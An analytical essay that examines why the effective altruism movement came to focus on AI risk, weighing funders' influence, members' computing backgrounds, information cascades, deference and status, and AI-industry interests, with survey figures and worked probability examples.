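Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to give less than it once did to work on catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics. JuanGarcia, who categorised all 89 organisations it supported in 2025, had the impression that it used to give more to nuclear risk and general preparedness for catastrophes. His best guess is that organisations working on these other risks received $161,000 between them in 2025, out of $34 million.

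This may have been a reasonable application of the movement's criteria, which include government spending on preventing nuclear war. If the criteria had counted only philanthropic money, MacArthur's departure would have been a much stronger reason to step in.

### Shaping a field without giving orders

A funder can change which beliefs are common in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that equal numbers of graduates want to work on AI and on pandemics, and that a funder accepts the AI applicants at twice the rate. The field then has two people working on AI for every one working on pandemics. If the next applicants are interested in the two problems in the same proportion as the previous round's hires, because those hires teach and recruit them, the ratio among new staff becomes four to one. In the following round it reaches eight to one, even though the funder's preference has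 stayed the same.

Open Philanthropy was well placed to start such a process, though the real one is less tidy. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants for reducing extreme risks from AI by 2023. The money paid for courses, fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, so a student could encounter the funder's priorities at every stage of a career. Campos and Schiff think it is difficult to overstate how much this let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology.

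The effect is clearest within AI safety. MIRI's staff expected AI to become powerful suddenly and thought it extremely hard to make safe. Campos and Schiff say that, from about 2015, money and influence moved to people who expected gradual progress, thought the technical problems more manageable, and wanted to work closely with AI companies. The three figures they single out are Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano. Many people in the field still hold MIRI's view, but far more of the jobs suit people who hold the other view.

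People in a field like this have trouble noticing when their funder is wrong. An environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide or count the fish in a river, but Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevented. Grant-makers therefore have to judge projects by their own theories about how AI will develop, which gives applicants good reason to learn those theories.

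Luke Kemp, the Cambridge researcher who led *Climate Endgame*, told MIT Technology Review that a small number of funders had "a very particular ideology" and, consciously or not, favoured ideas that resonated with it. He said researchers had to speak the same language to advance. When he and Carla Zoe Cremer published a critique of existential risk research in 2021, they said some senior scholars had tried to stop it, fearing that criticism of the movement's central figures would cost people their funding.

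This is evidence that people feared losing grants, which is enough to keep some of them quiet, but not that a funder punished anyone. Kemp himself was working at a centre that Tallinn had helped to found.

JuanGarcia noticed that many earlier recipients of Tallinn's money had moved mainly or entirely into AI in the year or two before 2025. They may have followed the grants or reacted to the same advances in AI as the funders did.

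Other foundations only slightly offset Coefficient Giving's dominance of the field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for meetings between AI scientists from different countries.

### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy could answer the charge that it backed a single ideology by pointing to its policy of "worldview diversification", which Karnofsky described in December 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping people alive today, helping animals or protecting the long-term future. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, even if one of them seemed to offer the most good per dollar. Karnofsky argued that returns diminish as a funder puts more into any one area, and that experience in several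 areas would make it easier to change course later.

The policy helps explain why the movement's largest funder still pays for malaria nets and better conditions for hens. It doesn't reserve money for work on pandemics or nuclear war, which compete with AI for the share set aside for the long-term future, so a funder could follow it and still put nearly all its existential-risk money into AI.

Funders have also paid people to argue against them. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of the movement in June 2022, and that September the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. The fund collapsed seven weeks later. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest with $225,000 in prizes. One winning essay argued that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and another that AI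 systems were very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default. Open Philanthropy also paid for the eight-week study in which sceptics of AI risk kept to their views.

Few foundations do as much to find their own mistakes. But a sceptic who won $50,000 for an essay would still have had to find another job, while a researcher who shares the funder's outlook can expect a salary for years. Most of the people who read the essay already worked on AI risk.

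### If the donors had stayed away

Some people in AI safety think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 did harm by helping the company speed up AI. Campos and Schiff attribute to Moskovitz the reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. The right question about donors and the movement's focus on AI is likewise what would have happened without their money.

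Without Thiel, the Singularity Institute might have closed before Yudkowsky wrote most of the essays that Tallinn read. EA's founders would still have known Bostrom, but fewer programmers would have arrived already worried about AI. Without Musk, Open Philanthropy would have had one less sign that respected researchers took the problem seriously. Without Moskovitz and Tuna, 80,000 Hours would probably still have ranked AI first in 2016, since the field's tiny budget was the main reason AI scored so well, though the people who took its advice would have had far fewer jobs to apply for.

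The strong version therefore fails. Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn, MacAskill recruited Bankman-Fried, and Karnofsky's staff chose AI for Moskovitz and Tuna. Thiel's case is different, but he ended up frustrated with the institute he paid for. The weak version explains much of what happened after 2016, including how fast AI safety grew and which kinds of research it favoured.

The source of the money also influenced which ideas could get funded. Around 2010 a large share of the world's new fortunes belonged to people who had written software or invested in it. Yudkowsky's essays, full of computer code and jokes about physics, were the kind of writing a retired programmer like Tallinn might spend a year reading. Someone with an equally good argument about arms control treaties would have had a harder time finding a reader with millions to give.

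## Did the movement choose a problem that suited its members?

Few effective altruists had Tallinn's money, but many could also write software. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 community demographics and characteristics* reports that computer science was the subject they had most often studied, followed by mathematics and philosophy. People with that training may have preferred AI to arms control because they could do more about AI. They may also have enjoyed hearing that the world's most pressing problem needed their skills.

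### Who joined

In *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan 2019), 1,916 members named the subjects they had studied. Computer science and mathematics were again the most common, and a majority had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Philosophy had fallen to fifth. Software engineering was also the field in which members most often had at least three years of work experience or graduate study.

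Members' jobs were more varied than their degrees. In 2020, Moss found that members who had finished studying were spread about equally across six kinds of career: business jobs they did to fund donations, other business jobs, EA charities, other charities, government, and think tanks or advocacy. In 2024, 19 percent said research was their main way of having an impact, and 15 percent said earning money to donate was.

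The median age in 2024 was 31, up from 25 ten years earlier. In 2019, 39 percent of respondents lived in the United States and 16 percent in Britain. *EA Survey 2024* shows that London's share of members has held steady and Washington's has generally grown. The San Francisco Bay Area, the centre of the AI industry, has a smaller share than it had in the early surveys.

### Playing to one's strengths

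The kinder explanation is comparative advantage: people do the most good where their skills give them the biggest edge. Suppose a programmer would get twice as much done in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. For her, the value of AI work relative to pandemic work is then double what a general comparison of the two problems implies. A virologist's skills would shift the comparison toward pandemics.

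How much members' skills matter depends on how far AI leads other problems. On Ord's and Lewis's figures, an extra dollar spent on AI safety in 2016 did 460 times as much good as one spent on preventing pandemics. If the same ratio applied to an extra year of work, a virologist would have had to be more than 460 times as good at preventing pandemics as at AI safety to do more good by staying in their field. By 2026 the ratio on those figures was only 1.7, so being twice as good at one kind of work could settle the choice. Comparative advantage is therefore a better reason for a programmer to choose AI now than it was in 2016, when the movement's own formula put AI first for almost anyone.

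Early career advice in EA also made people's skills nearly irrelevant to their choice of cause. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) recounts an estimate by 80,000 Hours that an average doctor saves about four years of healthy life annually by treating patients, but could save about 300 by giving a tenth of a $150,000 salary to the best charities. By that reasoning, a programmer could keep writing software and donate money for mosquito nets. Jeff Kaufman, a computer science graduate, did much the same, according to Swarthmore College's *Software Engineer Jeff Kaufman '08 on Effective Altruism*. He worked at Google in order to give money away, and began donating half of his income in 2009.

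People's skills affect which cause suits them only if they work on it themselves rather than donate to it. In August 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, observed that some EA organisations were moving away from earning to give and towards jobs such as development economics at the World Bank. This shift made members' training more relevant just before the movement's main organisations chose AI.

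EA's leaders seem to have thought they had more technical people than policy people. Asked around 2019 which talents the movement would need most over the next five years, they named government and policy expertise most often, with 13 percent of answers, while machine learning got about 7 percent. A group short of policy people would have been badly placed to work on nuclear weapons. But comparative advantage takes a movement's members as given, and EA was recruiting the whole time, so it could have looked for more diplomats and virologists.

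### The computer science majors

After the 2015 EA Global conference, Dylan Matthews gave an unkind explanation for the movement's focus on AI. He concluded in a Vox article, extracted by NextBillion as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that research in their own field would do more than anything else to protect humanity. He thought the movement's lack of diversity had narrowed its thinking.

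Matthews also attacked an argument he had heard from attendees, that reducing AI risk was worthwhile even if the chance of success was minute, because so many future lives were at stake. He cited Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² possible lives, which assumes that people settle other star systems and learn to run minds on computers. At that scale, giving $1,000 to MIRI would be a bargain if it cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ and worthless if it cut the risk by 10⁻⁶⁶, and he didn't believe anyone could tell which was nearer the truth. If he was right, people could easily pick the number that favoured the work they already wanted to do.

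Alexander replied that some made-up numbers are clearly worse than others. He calculated that an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ is ten times less likely than this sequence: a researcher wins the lottery for the second week in a row, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election, and just afterward a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb strike the researcher in quick succession.

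Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015) denies that the case for AI safety work depends on tiny probabilities. It quotes an estimate that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Nobody calls volunteering irrational because of those odds, and Carey saw no reason to think the odds for AI safety work were much worse.

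As for self-interest, Carey complained that people worried about AI couldn't win. If they weren't computer scientists, critics called them ignorant, and if they were, critics called them self-serving. In his view they were a healthy mixture. Bostrom began as a philosopher, Stuart Russell was a professor of AI who came to share the worry during a sabbatical, and Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe. The examples show that the worry wasn't confined to one profession. They don't rule out bias, since all three men ended up with a problem that suited what they already knew. (Philosophers rarely get to help in an emergency, and deciding what values a machine should have is an exception.)

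Vanity is still a poor explanation for fearing AI in particular. A programmer who wanted to feel important could have decided that poor countries needed better software. Kaufman worked on a mobile money system in West Africa. At the same 2015 conference, he gave a talk, *Why Global Poverty?*, weighing poverty against existential risk, animal suffering and movement growth. Fearing AI is also awkward for people in computing, because it implies that their colleagues may be doing terrible harm.

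In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed with Matthews that the movement should become more diverse and less pleased with itself, but pointed out that only a minority of members focused on AI.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the technology. He now works for Coefficient Giving, which makes him less independent than he was in 2015. But he also describes his earlier bias. He thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist, and so refused to take seriously any idea that required much imagination. Professional habits can therefore make a journalist slow to notice a danger, as well as making a programmer quick to notice one.

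He doesn't return to his remark about computer science majors. They could have been right about AI and still have noticed it early because they liked computers.

### What a newcomer could do

In 2012, someone worried about AI could read LessWrong for free, post a criticism and perhaps get an answer from Yudkowsky. MIRI published a research agenda of open mathematical problems in 2014, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* added five practical ones in 2016. One of these was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that would let it clean the room faster, and a student with a laptop could start work on a simple version of it.

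Credentials mattered little. Chris Olah, whom Matthews met in 2015, has no university degree, yet Matthews credits him with more or less founding the study of the inner workings of neural networks. An interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that none of the main advocates for EA's causes had an academic or professional background in them. Yudkowsky, for instance, had dropped out of high school.

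Biosecurity was harder to take up at home than AI safety, because experiments on dangerous pathogens require years of training and a secure laboratory. Newcomers also had less freedom to show their ability by publishing. Describing a new way for an AI system to go wrong can make someone's name in AI safety, but publishing a new way to start a pandemic may help a terrorist. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept engineered pathogens out of the debate because of this risk.

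Governments own nuclear weapons, classify much of the information about them and negotiate the treaties. A career in nuclear policy usually requires a job in government or at a think tank with good government contacts, and outsiders have few ways to test their ideas.

Effective altruists had overcome similar obstacles before. Taillandier and colleagues describe how Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on tropical diseases when he had a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and no experience of the subject. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to help detect new pathogens by sequencing waste water, work that needs programmers as well as biologists.

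The main training programmes in AI safety also came too late to explain the original choice. MATS took its first fellows several years after 80,000 Hours put AI first. The field was still small in 2016, and a newcomer would have found plenty to read but very few jobs. Open Philanthropy's money created many of the later openings, and it could have created more in biosecurity. Once those openings existed, they gave programmers worried about AI a way into the field, though MATS still turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

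### Which came first, the programmers or the cause?

Technical people might have joined EA because it took AI seriously. Alternatively, AI might have gained support because technical people had already joined and found the arguments easier to accept than other members did. Surveys could help tell these explanations apart.

| Evidence | If technical people joined because of AI | If AI rose because technical people had joined |
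|---|---|---|
| Timing | The technical share grows after AI becomes prominent | Technical people are numerous before most members favour AI |
| Changes of mind | AI's supporters mostly favoured it when they joined | AI's supporters mostly came round to it later |
| Reasons for joining | Many would have stayed away if EA had ignored AI | Most would have joined anyway |
| Differences between members | Technical newcomers favour AI more than technical veterans do | Technical members favour AI more than others who joined at the same time |

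The dates mostly suggest that the programmers joined before the movement came to focus on AI. Computer science and mathematics were already the subjects members had most often studied in 2018 and 2019, when members still rated global poverty above AI. In Dullaghan's sample, 45 percent of the computer scientists had joined since 2017, while about half of all respondents had been involved for three years or less, so there is no sign of a late rush of programmers. The San Francisco area's share of members also fell, although an influx of AI enthusiasts might have made the movement grow fastest there.

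Programmers had a reason to join that had nothing to do with AI. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP in an article in The Standard that a data-driven movement more readily attracts people who base their decisions on data. He thought it might appeal more to engineers and software developers than to humanities graduates.

Many members also turned to existential risk after they joined. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* made respondents choose one broad cause. Among those who chose the long-term future, which included catastrophic risks, 55 percent had switched causes since joining, compared with 16 percent of those who chose global poverty.

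Some people do join for a particular cause. In *EA Survey* (Elsey and Moss), 32 percent thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if EA had largely ignored the causes that interested them most at the time, while 57 percent thought they probably would have. These figures cover every cause, and people may misjudge what they would have done. Elsey and Moss also found that recent recruits rated most causes higher than earlier recruits did, so their enthusiasm wasn't specific to AI.

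People's route into the movement predicted their priorities. Rethink Charity found that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of calling AI a top priority, after allowing for other characteristics. If a similar non-member had a 20 percent chance of doing so, the LessWrong member's chance would be about 38 percent. People who came through 80,000 Hours also favoured AI more, while those who came through The Life You Can Save, Peter Singer's charity, favoured poverty more. But LessWrong members had read Yudkowsky's arguments as well as being good with computers, so the finding doesn't show which of these led them to favour AI. All the factors in these models together also explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

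None of these results compares computer scientists' ratings of AI directly with those of philosophers or economists, which would be the best test of Matthews's claim. But the claim fits the movement's leaders badly. Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead were philosophers, and Karnofsky had worked at a hedge fund. MIT Technology Review argues that social class and a technocratic worldview linked the early leaders. That may be so, but several of them held the same worldview when they started out supporting mosquito nets.

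Members' attraction to certain philosophical ideas may matter more than their technical skill. Pedersen and Moss found that members rated AI higher if they put the long-term future first, accepted small chances of large benefits, or expected digital minds to account for most of the future's value. These ideas were not strongly linked to ratings of biosecurity or nuclear security, so they may help explain why some members favour AI over other existential risks.

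One analysis in the 2019 survey included field of study, along with gender, politics and how active people were in the community. Activity had the strongest link to members' priorities, and the most active members were the most likely to rank AI as their top priority.

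## Did deference and status spread the belief?

Active members may prioritise AI risk because they have studied the arguments for longer, or because they have adopted the view from people they admire. Researchers can hardly tell these explanations apart with a survey, because someone who adopts a belief from a friend usually holds it sincerely and can repeat the friend's arguments.

Social influence might explain how worry about AI spread from a few people to thousands of others, and why it has lasted, but it doesn't explain why the first few people worried.

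### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how sensible people can all end up agreeing on the basis of very little evidence. An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen other people's choices does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. Nobody in the model wants to conform or fears being punished.

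Suppose people join EA one at a time, and each chooses between working on AI and working on pandemics. One is the better choice, and at the start nobody has any idea which. Each person does some private research, which points to the better choice 60 percent of the time. They can also see what earlier people chose, but not what those people found. Anyone who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

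Ann chooses first, and she picks AI because her research points to it. Bob can infer what she found from her choice. If his research also points to AI, he chooses it too. If it points to pandemics, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that both chose AI. If AI is the better choice, the chance that both would choose it was 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½), or 48 percent. If pandemics are the better choice, it was 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½), or 28 percent. The odds that AI is the better choice are therefore 48 to 28, a probability of 63 percent. If Carol's own research points to pandemics, the probability falls to 53 percent, which is still more than half, so she should choose AI whatever she found.

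The next person, Dan, then can't learn anything about Carol's research from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

| Earlier people | Chance that the next person should ignore their own research | Odds on AI if all the earlier people chose it independently | Odds on AI if they all chose it after seeing earlier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
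| 4 | 94% | 5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 99% | 11 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 58 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

Ann's research alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and a hundred people who all work on AI could be only slightly stronger evidence than that. With research this weak, people who joined a cascade late would be right 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if they had relied only on their own research. If 101 people had published their findings and the next person had followed the majority, she would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

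A trusted leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ann's research is right 61 percent of the time and everyone else's is still right 60 percent of the time. Bob should now follow her even if his own research points to pandemics, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right only 61 percent of the time, less often than when nobody was better informed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call people like Ann "fashion leaders". They mention a remedy from the Talmud, in which judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't copy senior ones.

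### How well does EA fit the model?

Career choices can start a cascade. Other people can see whether someone works on AI or on pandemics, but a stated probability reveals more about that person's private evidence, because it can change slightly when the evidence does. Cascades generally don't form when people choose from a continuous range like this and their choices respond to what they know. Effective altruists state probabilities unusually often, and they also publish long explanations of their reasoning. Karnofsky's account of why he changed his mind, for example, lets readers examine his evidence as well as his conclusion.

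Published reasons help less if they all come from the same few people, because ten essays that repeat Bostrom's argument add up to only one argument. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with long involvement in EA, also argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that people who think AI is very dangerous have a strong reason to find, polish and share arguments for that view, while people who doubt it mostly do something else. If each side had ten good arguments, but believers wrote up eight and sceptics wrote up two, a diligent newcomer would find the case for danger four times as strong as the case against.

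Sempere still considered AI risk important, but he objected to people treating catastrophe as nearly certain. Selection of this kind explains very high estimates better than it explains concern about AI in general.

Cascades are also fragile. In the example, one published finding in favour of pandemics, no more reliable than anyone else's research, would lower the probability that AI was the better choice to 53 percent. The next person's own research could then change their choice again. EA's focus on AI has survived much bigger challenges, including Garfinkel's doubts, Thorstad's papers and the superforecasters' low estimates. Rapid progress in AI was evidence on the other side, so this isn't a clean test of whether the focus was a cascade. But if it had been purely a cascade, it should have wavered more than it did.

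Members also disagree too much about longtermist causes for a cascade to have spread through the whole movement, but one could still have occurred among people who work on AI risk.

If people were penalized for disagreeing, their agreement would be harder to break than a cascade. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity in groups that punish deviants or whose members like to conform. Small shocks don't break that conformity, and it gets stronger the longer it lasts.

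### Status and jobs

Agreement can bring rewards even if nobody punishes sceptics. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes someone who never found the arguments convincing, and so never made friends in the field, less likely to get the job. A funder's preferences can have a similar effect.

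In the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Someone in that position who stopped believing in the danger might lose much more than an argument. (Transformer says its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is criticising a world to which it belongs.)

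Online forums provide another kind of status. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check each newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit with the community's standards. Some users' votes also count for more than others'. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. Such rules keep out a lot of nonsense, but they also give established members more say over which ideas newcomers see.

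LessWrong's readers have also rewarded criticism. They gave Karnofsky's 2012 case against the Singularity Institute one of the highest scores the site had seen, and he later had more influence over AI safety than almost anyone else. He was an unusual critic, though, because people hoped he would fund them.

The fullest study of how these influences fit together is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They qualitatively analyse how the group develops and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

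Ahmed and colleagues conclude that community-building and research sustain each other, and that members carry their ideas into companies, universities and government. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student decides on a career in AI risk, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings, so one community supplies the student's reading, career plan and professional literature.

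The study appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue with a critical slant. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors' view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether AI safety is unusually self-contained. Their four sites also don't explain the choice of AI over pandemics, since clubs, forecasts and prizes could have spread a fear of engineered viruses just as well.

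### What dissenters say

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that researchers defined the subject using transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's wellbeing, views that few people outside the field hold. They wanted researchers to study extinction without assuming any particular idea of utopia, and more people to have a say in which risks society takes.

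Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in the disputes over publishing the paper. She said that some readers had accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions, but that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments, disagreed respectfully and helped to improve it.

Her account is first-hand evidence that criticism had negative social consequences. Some of these may have been fair, since some reviewers may have thought the paper was weak. The dispute was also about existential risk research as a whole, so it is stronger evidence of pressure to accept the field's assumptions than of pressure to focus on AI.

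For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed about twenty effective altruists who doubted that AI was an existential risk or thought EA was overrating it. Many gave reasons unrelated to the community, such as expecting AI to progress gradually, so that people could correct mistakes along the way. Others found the AI safety community closed and its members too alike in their thinking. Trötzmüller sought out sceptics rather than sampling at random, so we can't estimate from his interviews how common they are. The interviews do show that people could reject the case for prioritising AI risk and still consider themselves effective altruists.

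We hear least from people who left the movement. Torres, the former longtermist behind the TESCREAL thesis, became a prominent critic, but most people who lose interest in a movement stop answering its surveys and don't write essays about it.

### A closed literature?

Peer review by strangers can help stop a group from persuading itself. Until recently, most academics dismissed work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they saw it as "very fringe". He had earlier asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

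Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far safety researchers keep to themselves, compared with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers with whom.

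Roytburg and Miller found that, among people with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, safety or ethics. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the two labels.

This is good evidence of a partial divide. About half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Ethics researchers also co-authored mostly within their own field. Roytburg and Miller stress that 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was 53 percent with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects a few researchers having a great many co-authors. People can also read and cite researchers they never write with, which a study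 of co-authorship can't detect.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the two sides' goals were aligned and described difficulty reaching the right people and knowledge, so the divide need not come from hostility.

AI safety research has meanwhile become less closed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, and most of the peer-reviewed technical work appeared at mainstream conferences. This count comes from a critic of the field, who argues that it ignores racism. It includes work by many researchers with no connection to EA.

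Acceptance at a conference doesn't mean anyone has repeated the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent.

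Most of this evidence dates from after 2020, by which time 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy had already chosen to focus on AI. A closed literature could have helped to sustain that focus, but the studies don't show that it was the original cause.

### Why do engaged members favour AI?

In the 2024 EA Survey, highly engaged members wanted to give longtermist causes nine percentage points more of EA's resources than less engaged members did, a modest gap.

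Such a gap could appear without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40 of every 100 newcomers favour AI. Half of them become highly engaged, because they find jobs and conferences that suit them, while only a quarter of the other 60 do. The highly engaged group then has 20 people who favour AI and 15 who don't, so 57 percent of it favours AI, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. If some of the less engaged sceptics then leave, the movement as a whole also shifts towards AI.

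Selection can't be the whole explanation, because many members who favour work on the long-term future switched to it after joining. But the surveys that show this reached only people who had stayed, so they missed anyone who heard the case for AI, rejected it and left. The results therefore probably overstate how persuasive the case is to newcomers.

People who switched their focus to AI could have learned something or given in to pressure. Hearing the arguments isn't always enough to change someone's mind. The sceptics in the eight-week debate barely shifted their views, but they had started with strong ones, and an undecided student might be easier to persuade.

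The survey can't show whether people came to their beliefs through learning or social pressure. People answer it privately, so they have little reason to pretend, but social pressure can change what they sincerely believe. A newcomer who notices that the cleverest people in the group all worry about AI may read the arguments more generously, and may be right to do so.

### When deference makes sense

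Deferring to someone better informed is often the best way to be right. Suppose an expert is right 80 percent of the time, you are right 60 percent of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. When the two of you disagree on a yes-or-no question, the expert is right 73 percent of the time. Few effective altruists have time to study machine learning, virology and nuclear strategy, so they must rely on others for most of what they believe about existential risk.

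People who wanted to defer to experts on AI risk first had to decide who the experts were. Berger was at first inclined to defer to AI researchers, while Karnofsky came to give more weight to Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Deferring to experts could therefore lead people to either side. Newcomers who trusted Karnofsky were relying on his choice of experts as well as on the experts themselves.

Deference does less harm when people say they are deferring. Someone can follow a leader's view when choosing a career and still report her own estimate when asked. Some effective altruists encourage this by distinguishing a person's "independent impression", which is what she would believe if she didn't know anyone else's opinion, from the view she acts on. If Carol had told Dan what her own research found, he would have had evidence beyond Ann's and Bob's choices.

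EA also invites criticism, including through prize contests. Questioning the case for focusing on AI in 2018 evidently didn't end Ben Garfinkel's career in the field, since he later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute.

*Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay by about ten effective altruists, replied to this defence. It argued that the movement welcomes shallow criticism, such as suggestions for running a programme better, but resists deep criticism of its philosophical assumptions or of who holds power. It also said that members deferred too much to a few senior people and relied on blog posts where there was relevant academic research. The EA Forum's readers gave the essay a great many votes, which is evidence against its claim that the movement resists deep criticism. The group had still used a shared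 pseudonym because they feared for their careers.

Cliques, status and closed circles exist in every field, as Transformer concedes. Academics often marry each other, and the ethics researchers whom Roytburg and Miller studied also worked mostly among themselves. This answers the charge that EA is uniquely bad, but it doesn't make agreement within EA better evidence, since agreement can mislead in any field where people copy one another. People in AI safety also have less chance to discover their mistakes than people in most fields, because the catastrophe predicted in AI safety would happen only once.

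### Telling a cascade from good reasons

Independent opinions would be the best evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked the people it interviewed to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, but people can't forget what their colleagues think. It would be better to ask newcomers for their estimates of AI risk before they join a reading group, have some study the arguments alone and others study them with members, and then ask again. The arguments would explain an equal change in both groups, while social influence would explain a change found only among those who studied with members.

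The collapse of FTX in 2022 offers another test, because it damaged the reputations of several of EA's best-known figures. Members who believed in AI risk mainly because they admired those people should have become less worried, but AI's ratings kept rising. This is evidence against simple hero worship, although ChatGPT came out at about the same time and may have raised concern by itself. Members could also still defer to the many leaders at AI safety organisations who had nothing to do with FTX.

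Superforecasters, who are outside the group, agreed with EA about AI's rank among the existential risks, but did not share the high probabilities common among people who work on AI risk. Deference, status and selection are therefore more plausible explanations for those probabilities than for the ranking.

Surveys that followed the same people for several years, including after they left effective altruism, would show how much of the shift towards AI came from people changing their minds and how much from people leaving. Those who left could also say whether they had found the arguments weak or had grown tired of being the only person in their group who wasn't worried.

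## Did the AI industry's interests shape the choice?

Money, like friends and status, might keep people worried about AI. Critics disagree about whose interests the worry serves. AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction helps AI companies, while the Trump administration and its allies think a network funded by effective altruists spreads such talk to hold AI companies back.

### How fear could help AI companies

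Soon after FTX collapsed, Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that EA was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. This criticism is about EA's effects rather than its ideological roots, the subject of the TESCREAL thesis she later co-wrote. A company that warns that its product could end the world also advertises the product's power, and people who believe the warning may decide that they should build it first.

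Other researchers worried about how the warnings would affect lawmakers. In October 2023, when senators were proposing to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, Politico published an investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told its reporters that the focus on existential danger would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the message from EA's allies as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." He feared that Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest.

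Raji also thought that licensing would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, because only they could comply. If a licence cost $10 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not.

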